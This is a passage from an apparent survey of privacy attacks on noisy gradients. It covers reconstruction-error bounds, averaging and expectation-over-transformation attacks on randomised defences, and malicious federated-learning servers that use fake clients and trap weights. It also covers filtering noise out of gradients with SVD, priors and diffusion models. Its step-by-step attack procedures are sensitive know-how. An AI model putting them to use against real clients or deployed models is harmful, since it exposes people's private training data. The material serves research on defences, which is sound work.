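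The measure has the advantage of being specific to each example. In a network that Guo, Karrer and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the images with the least leakage were typical of their class, and those with the most were hard even for people to classify, which agrees with the membership results.

The bound covers only unbiased attacks. Attackers know roughly what photographs look like and pull their estimates towards that, which adds bias but reduces the overall error. Guo, Karrer and colleagues calculated a minimum squared error above 1 for every training image of a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, with noise added to the finished model rather than the gradients. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, point out that because pixel values lay between 0 and 1, an attacker who ignores the model and guesses 0.5 for every pixel has a squared error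 of at most 0.25. In another experiment by Guo, Karrer and colleagues, with much less noise, a real attack's error was below the bound on some images, probably because the attack was biased.

A Bayesian version of the bound also covers biased attackers, by adding the information in the attacker's prior knowledge to the Fisher information. Suppose a pixel's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and an attacker using the noisy gradient alone could also estimate it with a standard error of 0.25. Each source has a precision of 1/0.25², or 16. Together they have a precision of 32, so the smallest possible error is 1/√32, or about 0.18. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (Chen, Gürsoy and Lei, 2024) derives such a bound for noisy gradients. It requires the data to have a smooth probability distribution, and nobody knows the distribution of real photographs.

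### From information to reconstruction error

Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, connected the channel limit to reconstruction error. They proved that if the data have m values and the attacker obtains I nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the mean squared error is at least

(e^(2h/m) / 2πe) · e^(−2I/m).

Here h is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable they are before the attacker sees anything. For a 32×32 colour image, m is 3,072. The 7,200 bits in the example lower the floor to about 4% of its original level, while 0.7 bit lowers it by about 0.03%. The proof also covers biased attackers.

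Tan and colleagues then bounded I for clipped gradients with Gaussian noise added to their sum. Their limit for a whole batch is BS²/σ² nats, where B is the batch size, S the clipping length and σ the noise scale. Because this limit grows with the batch, they concluded that large batches weaken this kind of noise as a defence against reconstruction. However, the limit per image is the same for any batch size. For a batch of 64 with σ/S = 0.8, their formula gives 100 nats, which is twice as large as necessary because the derivation loses a factor of one half. The tighter limit of 50 nats is about 1.1 bits per image. In the experiment they offer as confirmation, the attack recovered the average of the client's images more accurately as the batch grew, which is weak evidence about the risk to any one image. If the client instead adds fixed noise to the averaged gradient, a larger batch improves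 protection even by their formula.

Their own defence adds noise to the training images instead of the gradient. A gradient computed from a noisy image cannot contain more information about the clean image than the noisy image does, so the same theory applies. They ran a gradient inversion attack on CIFAR-10 images with several limits on the information per round, and measured these mean squared errors:

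| Limit per round | LeNet (small network) | ResNet10 (deeper network) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 300 nats | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 100 nats | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 50 nats | 0.72 | 0.23 |

Less information meant worse reconstructions, as the theory predicts, but the theorem doesn't explain the size of the effect. Going from 50 to 300 nats lowers the proven minimum error by only about 15%, whereas the measured error on LeNet fell by more than half. Over the 10,000 rounds of training, the total information permitted is so large that the proven minimum is practically zero. The experiments are evidence that the noise hampers this attack, but they don't show that it would stop a better one.

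Bourne and Allison note that Tan and colleagues never estimated the entropy h and that their inequality becomes loose in high dimensions. The looseness matters because the pixels of real photographs can largely be predicted from one another, which makes h very low. Bourne and Allison estimated the entropy from sample images and worked with small blocks of a rotated image instead of the whole image. They also treated each noisy training step as a Gaussian channel and added up the information leaked about one image. This total depends only on how often training uses the image and on the noise multiplier, not on the number of parameters. Their analysis assumes an attacker who sees every step and knows all the other training images.

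The result is a bound on the attacker's error divided by the error of someone who knows only what such images generally look like, so 1 means that training reveals nothing useful. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the bound was 0.51 for noise that lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Researchers usually consider the corresponding privacy guarantee, ε = 16, weak. At ε = 8, the bound was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image datasets.

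The tested attack did worse than the bound allows. Most of the gap that could be explained came from the calculation's assumption that each block might receive all of the leaked information. Correcting this would raise the bound by 0.10 to 0.33. The bound is an average over images, and the attack reconstructed some individual images more accurately than the bound in tests.

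## Averaging the noise away

Noise can make a single released gradient almost useless to an attacker, but attackers often get several noisy copies of the same gradient. Averaging the copies shrinks the noise and leaves the gradient intact. The copies may come from repeated queries to a model, from different neurons within one update, or from successive rounds of training.

### The square-root rule

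Suppose an attacker has n copies of a gradient g, each with its own independent noise vector ξᵢ of scale σ. The average of the copies is

g + (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)/n.

The variances of independent random numbers add up, so each coordinate of the summed noise has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The noise scale of the average is therefore

σ/√n.

Averaging four copies halves the noise, and averaging 100 reduces it tenfold. From one noisy copy with σ = 1, the division attack estimated the neuron's input (2, −1, 3) as (3.9, −2, 4.3). After averaging 100 copies, its errors on the three inputs are typically about 0.11, 0.07 and 0.16. The attacker should average first and divide afterwards, because noise sometimes pushes a single copy's bias gradient close to zero, and dividing by it gives an enormous number that can spoil an average of quotients.

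The table shows what averaging does to the million-parameter gradient of length 1 when σ = 1.

| Copies | Noise scale of the average | Noise length | Cosine with true gradient | Matched filter, in standard deviations | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 100 | about 7,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

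With Gaussian noise, the average contains all the information the copies hold about the gradient, so no other way of combining them gives a better estimate. With Laplace noise, the median of each coordinate is a better estimate than the average. For large n, the median's error is about σ/√(2n), which the average would need twice as many copies to match.

A defender who expects to release n copies has to multiply σ by √n to keep the same protection, which is why differential privacy requires counting every release. For 10,000 copies, the defender needs 100 times as much noise.

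The rule assumes that every copy contains the same gradient and that the noise has zero mean and is independent between copies. If the noise in each pair of copies has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.1, averaging removes at most about two thirds of the noise's standard deviation, however many copies the attacker has.

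### Fresh noise and fixed noise

The simplest way to correlate the noise is to reuse it. A company that returns noisy gradients can compute the noise from the query and a secret key instead of drawing fresh noise for each answer. The same query then always gets the same answer, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating it. The key has to stay secret because an attacker who could reproduce the noise could subtract it.

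Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, protect a classifier's output probabilities with a fixed perturbation. They compute it from the input and a small hidden network whose weights never change, and they limit its size so that the classifier's top answer stays the same. Copies of the classifier trained on the perturbed probabilities for CIFAR-10 images were 29.6 percentage points less accurate than copies trained on the original ones. However, Ullah and Khojasteh note that attackers have learned to invert simpler perturbations of this kind.

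A customer can also get around fixed noise by querying slightly different inputs. Changing one pixel imperceptibly makes a new query with new noise, but the true gradient usually stays almost the same. Averaging over many such neighbours works much like averaging repeated queries, unless the neighbours are so far apart that their true gradients differ and the average blurs them.

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) used this method against defences that make the loss so rugged that the gradient at any one point is a poor guide. At each step, the attack adds small random changes to the current image, computes the gradient at each resulting point and follows the average. For two of the defences, which involved no fresh randomness, averaging over nearby points reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.2% to 30.7% and from 43.6%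 to 25.9%. Against randomised defences, an attacker can average over both nearby points and repeated runs.

### Attacking a randomised model

A model's owner can make the input gradients noisy by randomising the model, for example by resizing each image at random or switching off random neurons. Researchers usually test such defences against an attacker who has the model and knows how it draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw next.

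An adversarial input has to fool the model whatever the next draw turns out to be, so the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all draws. Write t for the random transformation, f for the model, L for the loss and E for the average over t. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)))] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)))].

The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the average loss by averaging gradients from separate draws. This is expectation over transformation (EOT):

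1. Start from the original image.
2. Run the current image through the model k times, with a new random draw each time, and compute the input gradient for each run.
3. Average the k gradients.
4. Move the image a small step along the average, or along its signs, and bring it back into the permitted range.
5. Return to step 2 until the model misclassifies the image reliably.

The attacker needs the gradient of the randomised model's average loss, and the average of the noisy gradients converges to this rather than to the gradient of the original model without randomness.

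In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The obfuscation came from randomness, from operations without a useful derivative, or from computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial inputs.

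One randomised defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off neurons in each layer. Its designers had tested it only with an attack that took a single step along one noisy gradient. Athalye and his co-authors averaged 10 gradients at every step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, with pixel changes of up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Besides averaging, they had to fix a numerical problem that made the gradients explode.

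Another defence randomly enlarges an image and pads it with zeros. The designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of size and padding combinations and left the model with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times it was tested.

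A third group of defences included random cropping and two ways of rebuilding a damaged image. EOT alone defeated the cropping. The rebuilding steps are random and lack usable derivatives, so the attack combined EOT with approximate derivatives. Accuracy under attack again fell to 0%.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also lists five warning signs that a defence merely hides its gradients, such as one-step attacks that outperform attacks with many steps. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection, which adds noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add, shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, it appeared to raise accuracy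 under attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy was 44.5%, lower than for the same network without noise.

### How much averaging an attack needs

Many attacks on randomised models work without explicit averaging. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated published attacks on five randomised defences but used only one gradient per step. They compensated by taking smaller steps or, for two of the defences, more steps. Success rates ranged from 96.1% to 100%. Against random resizing, 200 gradients were enough, whereas the original attack had used 30,000.

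This works because an attack that takes many small steps already averages. Each step follows one noisy gradient, but the errors of successive steps partly cancel while the image moves steadily in the right direction. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a convergence result that makes the point more precise. For a smooth, convex problem and a suitable step size, the error after T steps is of order

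1/T + v/√T,

where v is the standard deviation of the noise over the whole gradient. Averaging n gradients at each step replaces v with v/√n, so the second term becomes v/√(nT). That term depends only on the total number of gradients, nT, however the attacker divides them between steps and repeats. The first term favours more steps.

In practice, however, averaging can help against very noisy models. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the image, trying to make it give a particular wrong answer. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps and 10 gradients per step, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one gradient per step. The attacks follow only the signs of the gradient, which the convergence result does not cover. Averaging before taking the signs probably helps when many of the signs in a single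 gradient are wrong.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that plain EOT could also fail badly. They built a defence that applies random combinations of 33 image transformations, including blurring, cropping and added noise, and tuned it to be as robust as possible. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the model's accuracy was:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with 10 gradients per step | 85.5% |
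| Plain EOT | 70.8% |
| Attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 6.3% |

The attack averages the model's outputs over the random draws before computing the loss, which better matches how the defended model reaches its decision. It also uses a simpler loss and keeps running averages over past steps, so earlier gradients help reduce the noise. AutoAttack did so poorly partly because it usually stops once the model misclassifies an image, and a single misclassification by a randomised model may happen by chance.

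The improved attack made less difference on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%. The defence therefore seems to provide some real robustness there, but two versions of adversarial training without randomness reached 45% and 47%.

### Does the randomness itself protect anything?

Gao and colleagues argue that random changes to the input protect a model mostly by causing errors, and that the protection disappears as the owner removes those errors. They demonstrate this with a toy classifier that classifies a number by its sign. Each number comes from one of two bell curves, with means −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1. The table applies their formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift each input by 0.5.

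| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, classifier refitted | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise added, refitted, majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The noisy classifier gets fewer answers right under attack, but it scores better on the measure of robustness Gao and colleagues use, the share of correct answers that survive an attack (last column). That share rises only because accuracy without an attack falls even more. Refitting the classifier and taking a majority vote restore the accuracy and remove the apparent robustness. Real networks behaved similarly. Fine-tuning on randomly transformed images made them more accurate on such images, and attacks on them then succeeded nearly every time.

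Fresh randomness also lets an attacker submit the same adversarial input repeatedly until it works. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor. If a model classifies an input correctly with probability p on each try, it gets all N tries right with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and 100 tries, that is 37%. Repeating the input doesn't help against a model with fixed noise, because the model gives the same answer every time.

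Lucas and colleagues then fixed the random numbers in three defences to see how much robustness remained. Two stayed about as robust as before, though one of them, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies, needed about five copies per prediction. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. Three alternating patterns did as well as fresh noise. Most of DiffPure's robustness therefore comes from the denoising. The extra robustness from varying the noise may be real, since an input has to fool the model under several patterns at once, but the attack may also have worked poorly against a changing model.

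### Noise against attackers who only see outputs

Noise is a bigger obstacle for customers who must estimate gradients from predictions, because they divide the difference between two outputs by a small change in the input, which amplifies the noise.

Suppose a customer wants to know how fast the neuron's output rises with its first input. The true slope is the weight, 1. If the owner adds noise of scale 0.1 to each output and the customer raises the input by 0.1, the difference between the two outputs has noise of about 0.14. Dividing by 0.1 turns this into an error of 1.4, which is larger than the slope itself. The customer needs to repeat both queries 200 times to reduce the error to 0.1. In general, with output noise of scale s, a step of size μ and n repeats of each query, the error is

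√2 · s / (μ√n).

A bigger step also reduces the error. Raising the neuron's input by 10 instead of 0.1 gives an error of 0.014 without any repeats. This works because the neuron's output is a straight-line function of its input. A deep network's output is a curved function of its input, so a large step measures the wrong slope.

In experiments by Eustratiadis and colleagues, their smoothed attack reduced the accuracy of parametric noise injection on CIFAR-10 to 13.7% when it could use gradients, but only to 54.3% when it had to estimate them from outputs. Gao and colleagues likewise accept that randomness makes attacks harder when the attacker can make few queries.

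When queries are limited, each repeat leaves one fewer query for the search. *RobPI* (2026), a defence that adds noise to a prediction service's outputs, gives the example of an attacker with 300 queries, who can try 300 changes to the image without repeats but only 60 with five queries per change. In the tests, attacks worked best with two to four repeats, depending on the dataset and the attacker's goal. Adding the noise one layer earlier made averaging less effective, probably because later computations distort the noise so that it no longer averages out at the output.

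Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a random factor before computing the probabilities. This leaves the top answer unchanged but makes the scores vary from query to query. They report up to 80% more robustness against Square, an attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the right answer's score. Averaging still helps the attacker but takes considerably more queries. An attacker may be able to get round the defence with fewer queries if the service returns all the probabilities. The differences between their logarithms all contain the same random factor, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference by another. The defence also does nothing against attackers who use only the top answer.

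Dashtbani and colleagues see their results as an argument for fresh randomness. AAA, an earlier defence without randomness, reshapes the scores so that they often lead the attacker in the wrong direction. Dashtbani and colleagues defeated it by reversing direction whenever the search got stuck, which raised the success rate of attacks by more than 35%. This does not contradict Lucas and colleagues, whose attackers either have the model or need only one misclassification. Fresh noise seems useful mainly when the attacker must estimate gradients from scores and cannot make many queries.

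### Recent evaluations

Researchers who propose randomised defences now routinely test them with EOT, but often average only a few gradients. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that averaging 20 gradients per step instead of 5 lowered its own defence's accuracy under attack by 5.8 percentage points when pixels could change by 1/255, and by about 19 points when they could change by 4/255 or 8/255. At 8/255, the increase from 10 to 20 gradients accounted for 6.3 of those points. The attack was still improving at 20 gradients, so the true accuracy is probably lower than the lowest figure reported.

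*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a new randomised classifier after 100 attack steps with five gradients per step. That is far above the 45% to 47% for adversarial training in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues. However, adversarial images made on an ordinary network lowered the classifier's accuracy more than the randomised version of AutoAttack did, even though AutoAttack had access to the classifier itself. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists this pattern as a warning sign. The 2026 paper argues instead that the gradients are informative, because accuracy falls steadily as the attack takes more steps, from 79.8% after 10 to 76.1% after 100. A test with many more gradients per step would be more convincing.

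Evaluations can also make a defence look too weak. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) examines purification defences like DiffPure. These are so slow that evaluators often check each adversarial image with a single random run, and the resulting accuracy figures vary widely. When the researchers retested the images from an earlier attack, accuracy was substantially higher than the attack's original figure. They propose generating the adversarial images once and then checking them with many random runs. For one defence, this takes 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for repeating the whole evaluation.

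### Many copies inside one update

A server in federated learning may be able to reduce the noise by averaging even if it receives only one noisy update from a client. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this in a system that combined noise with secure aggregation.

In that system, the clients share the job of adding noise. To give the total a noise scale of σ, each of M clients adds noise of scale

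σ/√(M − 1).

With 100 clients, each adds only about a tenth of σ. This is enough if the server sees only the total and the other clients also add their share. But the server chooses who takes part. Boenisch and colleagues had it place one real client in a round with 99 fake ones that sent zeros and added no noise. The total was then the real client's update with a tenth of the intended noise, even though the cryptography worked as designed. They argue that the threat is realistic because Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to the training system for the company's phone keyboard for a research project.

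The server also gives the model trap weights, which make each neuron in the first layer respond to few examples. As a side effect, in a batch of 100 images, as many as 70 of the 1,000 neurons could respond to the same image and no other. The weight gradient of each of those neurons contains a multiple of the image plus independent noise. If the multiples were equal, the attacker could average the 70 gradients to reduce the noise by a factor of about 8.4.

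The server does not know in advance which neurons hold the same image, so it proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient to get a noisy candidate image.
2. Discard the candidates that contain more noise than signal.
3. Sort the rest into clusters of similar images, with at least twice as many clusters as there are images in the batch.
4. Average the candidates in each cluster.

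The averages were visibly clearer than the individual candidates, especially for images with many copies. The attack also recovered film reviews from noisy gradients. The server reconstructed each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model, and looked up the word with the nearest embedding. Small errors didn't matter as long as the right word was still the nearest. Another attack, which inserts an extra layer into the model, recovers each example only once, so there are no copies to average.

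Honest participants make the attack much harder. In rounds with 50 participants and 20 images each, Boenisch and colleagues varied how many were honest, counting the target:

| Honest participants out of 50 | Share of the target's images recoverable individually |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.250 |
| 30 | 0.133 |
| 40 | 0 |

Most of this protection seems to come from the other participants' data rather than their noise. The other participants' images blend with the target's in the total, so division no longer isolates a single image. The signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions only fell from 0.015 to 0.007. A server that can fake 30 of the 50 participants can still recover a quarter of the images.

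### Why large gradients leak more

Some images in the same batch came out much more clearly than others, although the client had added equally strong noise to every neuron. This happens because the attack divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient δ, which turns noise of scale σ on the weight gradient into noise of about σ/|δ| on the image. The noise in δ itself adds a further error. The neuron in the running example has δ = −2. If its output were 5.9 instead of 4, with 6 still the right answer, δ would be −0.1 and the noise on the recovered input would be 20 times larger. Examples that the model gets badly wrong therefore tend to leak more than those it handles well. For the same reason, the text attack occasionally failed when the model had classified a review correctly and the review's gradient was close to zero.

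Clipping does not even this out, because it limits the length of a whole layer's gradient and not each neuron's share. If a layer's gradient is clipped to length 1, each neuron's part has length about 0.03 when 1,000 neurons share the gradient equally, but length 1 when one neuron has all of it. The client adds the same noise in both cases.

Boenisch and colleagues sketched how a server could exploit this. The server adds a class that never occurs in the data and connects it strongly to only a tenth of the neurons in the first layer. The model then wrongly gives the new class a high score, and most of the resulting gradient goes to those neurons. In a test with 1,000 neurons, the images from those neurons had a signal-to-noise ratio above 1.5, higher than when the server spread the error over more neurons.

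In theory, concentrating an image's gradient in fewer neurons gives the attacker no more information about the image. Spreading a gradient of length 1 equally over k neurons reduces the signal in each by a factor of √k, but averaging the k copies reduces the noise by the same factor. In practice, concentration helps because the attacker no longer has to find the copies among the noise, and the division is more reliable.

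Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people who distrust the server should either not take part or add enough noise to protect themselves and accept the loss of accuracy. They would prefer a cryptographic protocol that adds the full noise before the server receives the total, but in 2023 they knew of none for gradients and expected the overhead to be impractical.

### The same data over many rounds

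Clients usually train on the same data in many rounds, and each round gives the server another noisy gradient. The model changes between rounds, so averaging the gradients directly would mix derivatives taken at different parameters. But the server has the model's parameters from every round, so it can reconstruct the example from each gradient and average the reconstructions, or search for one example that fits all the gradients.

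*Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that averages its reconstructions of people's locations. The clients train a model to predict where someone will go next, and each location stays in the training data for several rounds. The attack starts each round from the previous round's result, moves any guess that falls off the road network to the nearest road, and then averages all its reconstructions of the same point. It succeeded on 65.2% of locations in a New York dataset, compared with 43.4% for the 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues. The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, and Zheng and colleagues credit the road map with much of the improvement. Starting from the previous result may carry errors from one round into the next, and averaging does not remove errors shared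 across rounds.

The benefit of extra rounds shrinks as training succeeds. If the example's gradient has length s₁ in the first round, s₂ in the second and so on, an attacker who tests the right guess against all T rounds gets a combined reading of

√(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_T²) / σ

standard deviations. If the lengths stay the same, this grows with √T as before. But gradients shrink as the model learns. For the single neuron with a learning rate of 0.01, each clean training step makes the gradient 15% shorter, so the squares add up to at most 3.6 times the first. Any number of rounds is then worth less than four copies of the first gradient. Zheng and colleagues also found that reconstruction errors grew as the model converged.

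Large networks learn much more slowly than this neuron, so more rounds remain useful. A malicious server can avoid the problem by sending the same model repeatedly. If the client also uses the same batch, the server gets the same gradient with fresh noise each time, although a client that compares successive models would notice.

Random batches make averaging over rounds much less effective. Suppose a client uses a random 1% of its data each round, and the gradient for a given example has the same length whenever it appears. If the attacker knows which rounds included the example, 10,000 rounds give about 100 noisy copies of its gradient to average. An attacker who doesn't know has to add up the noise from all 10,000 rounds, and the result is no more accurate than a single round known to include the example. Randomly cropping or rotating the training images also helps the defence, because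 the attacker then averages different versions of an image. Taking several training steps before sending an update helps too, because the update then mixes gradients from different versions of the model.

Reusing the same noise in every round would stop the server from averaging it away, but the server could subtract one round's update from the next, which would cancel the noise exactly and leave the difference between two clean gradients. That difference also depends on the private data, and the server can try to invert it in the same way as an ordinary gradient.

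The data do not have to be identical from round to round either. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that learns to navigate a home and sends the server a gradient for every camera frame. Consecutive frames show mostly the same room. The attack uses a neural network trained beforehand on similar recordings to reconstruct each frame from its gradient and the frames before it. It reached a PSNR of 18.8 decibels in unfamiliar scenes and recovered the robot's actions almost perfectly. Longer sequences gave better pictures, but with diminishing returns. Bhujel and colleagues expect the attack to weaken if the robot combines several training steps into one update. They conclude from their tests of defences that noise may have to protect the sequence as a whole rather than each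 gradient separately.

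## Filtering noise out of a single gradient

An attacker with only one noisy copy of a gradient cannot average the noise away, but usually knows some features that the clean gradient, or the data behind it, must have. Random noise almost never has those features, so the attacker can remove most of it. The gradients of fully connected layers have one such feature regardless of the data.

### Rows that repeat the same input

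Suppose three neurons receive the input (2, −1, 3), and the derivatives of the loss with respect to their outputs are −2, 1 and 3. Each neuron's weight gradient is its derivative times the input, so the layer's gradient is a matrix with rows (−4, 2, −6), (2, −1, 3) and (6, −3, 9). Every row is a multiple of the input, so the matrix has rank one. A batch of B examples produces a gradient of rank at most B, because each example contributes a rank-one matrix to the average. By contrast, a 768×768 matrix of independent noise has rank 768.

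The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, each with a size called its singular value. The matrix above has only one piece, of size 14, which is the length of (−2, 1, 3) times the length of (2, −1, 3). To filter a noisy gradient, the attacker decomposes it and keeps only the few largest pieces. With a batch of one, each row of the largest piece is a multiple of the same estimate of the layer's input. This resembles the attack by Boenisch and colleagues that averages neurons holding the same image, but the decomposition determines each neuron's weight.

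### The detection threshold

Filtering works only if the signal stands out from the noise. In an n×m matrix of Gaussian noise of scale σ, the largest singular value is about σ(√n + √m). Many weight matrices in BERT are 768×768, and for that size and σ = 0.0001 it is about 0.0055. Random matrix theory shows that, in large matrices, a rank-one signal stands out if its own singular value is above

σ(nm)^(1/4).

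Here the threshold is 0.0001 × √768, or about 0.0028. It is lower than the noise's largest singular value, 0.0055, because adding noise increases the signal's singular value. In a square matrix, a signal of size s above the threshold has a singular value of about s + nσ²/s after noise is added. A signal of 0.0028 therefore appears at 0.0055, the same as the largest noise value, and a signal of 0.01 appears at 0.0108, well above it. If the signal is below the threshold, the largest pieces of the noisy matrix are almost unrelated to it.

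Above this threshold, filtering can recover most of the clean gradient's direction. A rank-one gradient with a singular value of 0.01 has a length of 0.01, while the noise has a length of 0.077. The cosine between the noisy and clean gradients is only 0.13, but it rises to about 0.92 when the attacker keeps just the largest singular component. This works because a rank-one matrix of this size depends on about 1,500 numbers rather than 590,000, so most of the noise doesn't fit that form. An attacker who already has the right guess can use a matched filter, which would detect a signal of 0.0005 in the same noise.

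Larger batches make filtering harder. If four examples would each produce a singular value of 0.01 alone, and their pieces are at right angles, their average has four singular values of 0.0025, just below the threshold. Even when the singular values are above the threshold, the attacker learns only which combinations of inputs are possible, because the decomposition returns mixtures of the examples. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing method, the Cocktail Party Attack, that separates such mixtures with a technique similar to independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources.

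The gradient's rank also depends on the type of layer. In a language model, each word or word fragment adds a separate term to the gradient. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights all over an image, each position adds one. A single photograph or long text can therefore produce a gradient of full rank.

### Skipping the noisy layers

Some defences add noise to only one part of the network, and an attacker may be able to ignore that part. Yue and colleagues cite an argument by Balunović and colleagues that an attacker can bypass the Soteria defence because it perturbs only one layer.

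PRECODE looks more robust because it replaces some features with a random draw that also affects the gradients of other layers. Scheliga and colleagues, who had designed PRECODE, bypassed it in 2022, although Yue and colleagues wrote that an attacker cannot do so. The attack leaves the gradients of PRECODE and all later layers out of the comparison. It works because the layers before PRECODE still receive clean inputs. The random draw changes only the derivatives that come back to them, so in a fully connected layer, for example, each row of the gradient is still a multiple of the clean input. Scheliga and colleagues proposed adding noise to part of the remaining gradient to counter this attack.

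### The most probable image

Knowledge about images can help where the structure of the gradient does not. Write x for a possible private image, g(x) for the gradient it would produce and g̃ for the noisy gradient that the attacker has. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | g̃) ∝ p(g̃ | x) · p(x).

The factor p(g̃ | x) is the probability that noise would turn g(x) into g̃. The factor p(x), called the prior, says how plausible the image was before the attacker saw the gradient. With Gaussian noise, the most probable image is the one that minimises

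‖g̃ − g(x)‖² / (2σ²) − log p(x).

The squared distance that Zhu and colleagues used is therefore the right choice for Gaussian noise if the attacker considers all images equally plausible. Balunović and colleagues showed in 2022 that other attacks also approximate the ideal attack under different assumptions.

The noise distribution determines how the attacker should measure the mismatch. For Laplace noise, the first term becomes √2/σ times the sum of the absolute differences, which gives less weight to extreme values than the squared distance does. In a large network, using this sum instead of the squared distance helps the attacker about as much as halving the noise variance would. If each layer has its own noise scale, the attacker divides each layer's squared mismatch by that layer's noise variance. Very noisy layers then get little weight, and skipping a layer is the extreme case in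 which its weight is zero.

The angle that Geiping and colleagues measured also has a place here. A client that clips its gradient changes the gradient's length but not its direction. An attacker who doesn't know the scaling factor c can choose the one that fits best, and the smallest value of ‖g̃ − c·g(x)‖² is

‖g̃‖² (1 − cos²),

where cos is the cosine between g̃ and g(x). For Gaussian noise, the best image is then the one whose gradient makes the smallest angle with the noisy gradient, apart from the prior.

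Geiping and colleagues' penalty for variation between neighbouring pixels is a crude prior. Neural networks trained on large collections of photographs supply much better ones. The mismatch term shrinks as σ grows, so the reconstruction depends more on the prior when the gradient is noisier.

### Cleaning the image or the gradient

Yue and colleagues clean the reconstructed image. Their attack works in four steps:

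1. Shrink a random starting image by a factor of 4 in each direction, which reduces the unknowns for a 128×128 colour image from 49,152 to 3,072.
2. Enlarge it again and compute the gradient it would produce.
3. Adjust the small image until this gradient is as close as possible to the client's.
4. Enlarge the result and pass it through a neural network that has learned to restore blurred and noisy photographs.

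Both the shrinking and the restoration were necessary. Together they improved LPIPS, a neural network's score of how different two images look, from 0.7 to 0.2. They also reduced the number of adjustments from about 10,000 to 100.

In the tests, clients trained on batches of 16 images for five passes before sending an update. When the noise vector was as long as the clipped gradient, the attack still recovered most of the structure of the images. When it was ten times as long, some structure remained visible, but the noise severely reduced the trained model's accuracy. Yue and colleagues conjecture that an attack always exists unless the gradient carries almost no information about the data. This claim is stronger than their experiments can show, since an attacker may be unable to extract the information.

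Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Mjölnir*, instead clean the gradient with a diffusion model. Developers add noise to clean examples in many small steps and train the model to predict the noise. The trained model can then reverse the process, gradually turning noise into a plausible new example. Liu and colleagues noticed that a client protecting its gradient with noise has in effect carried out the noise-adding half of this process.

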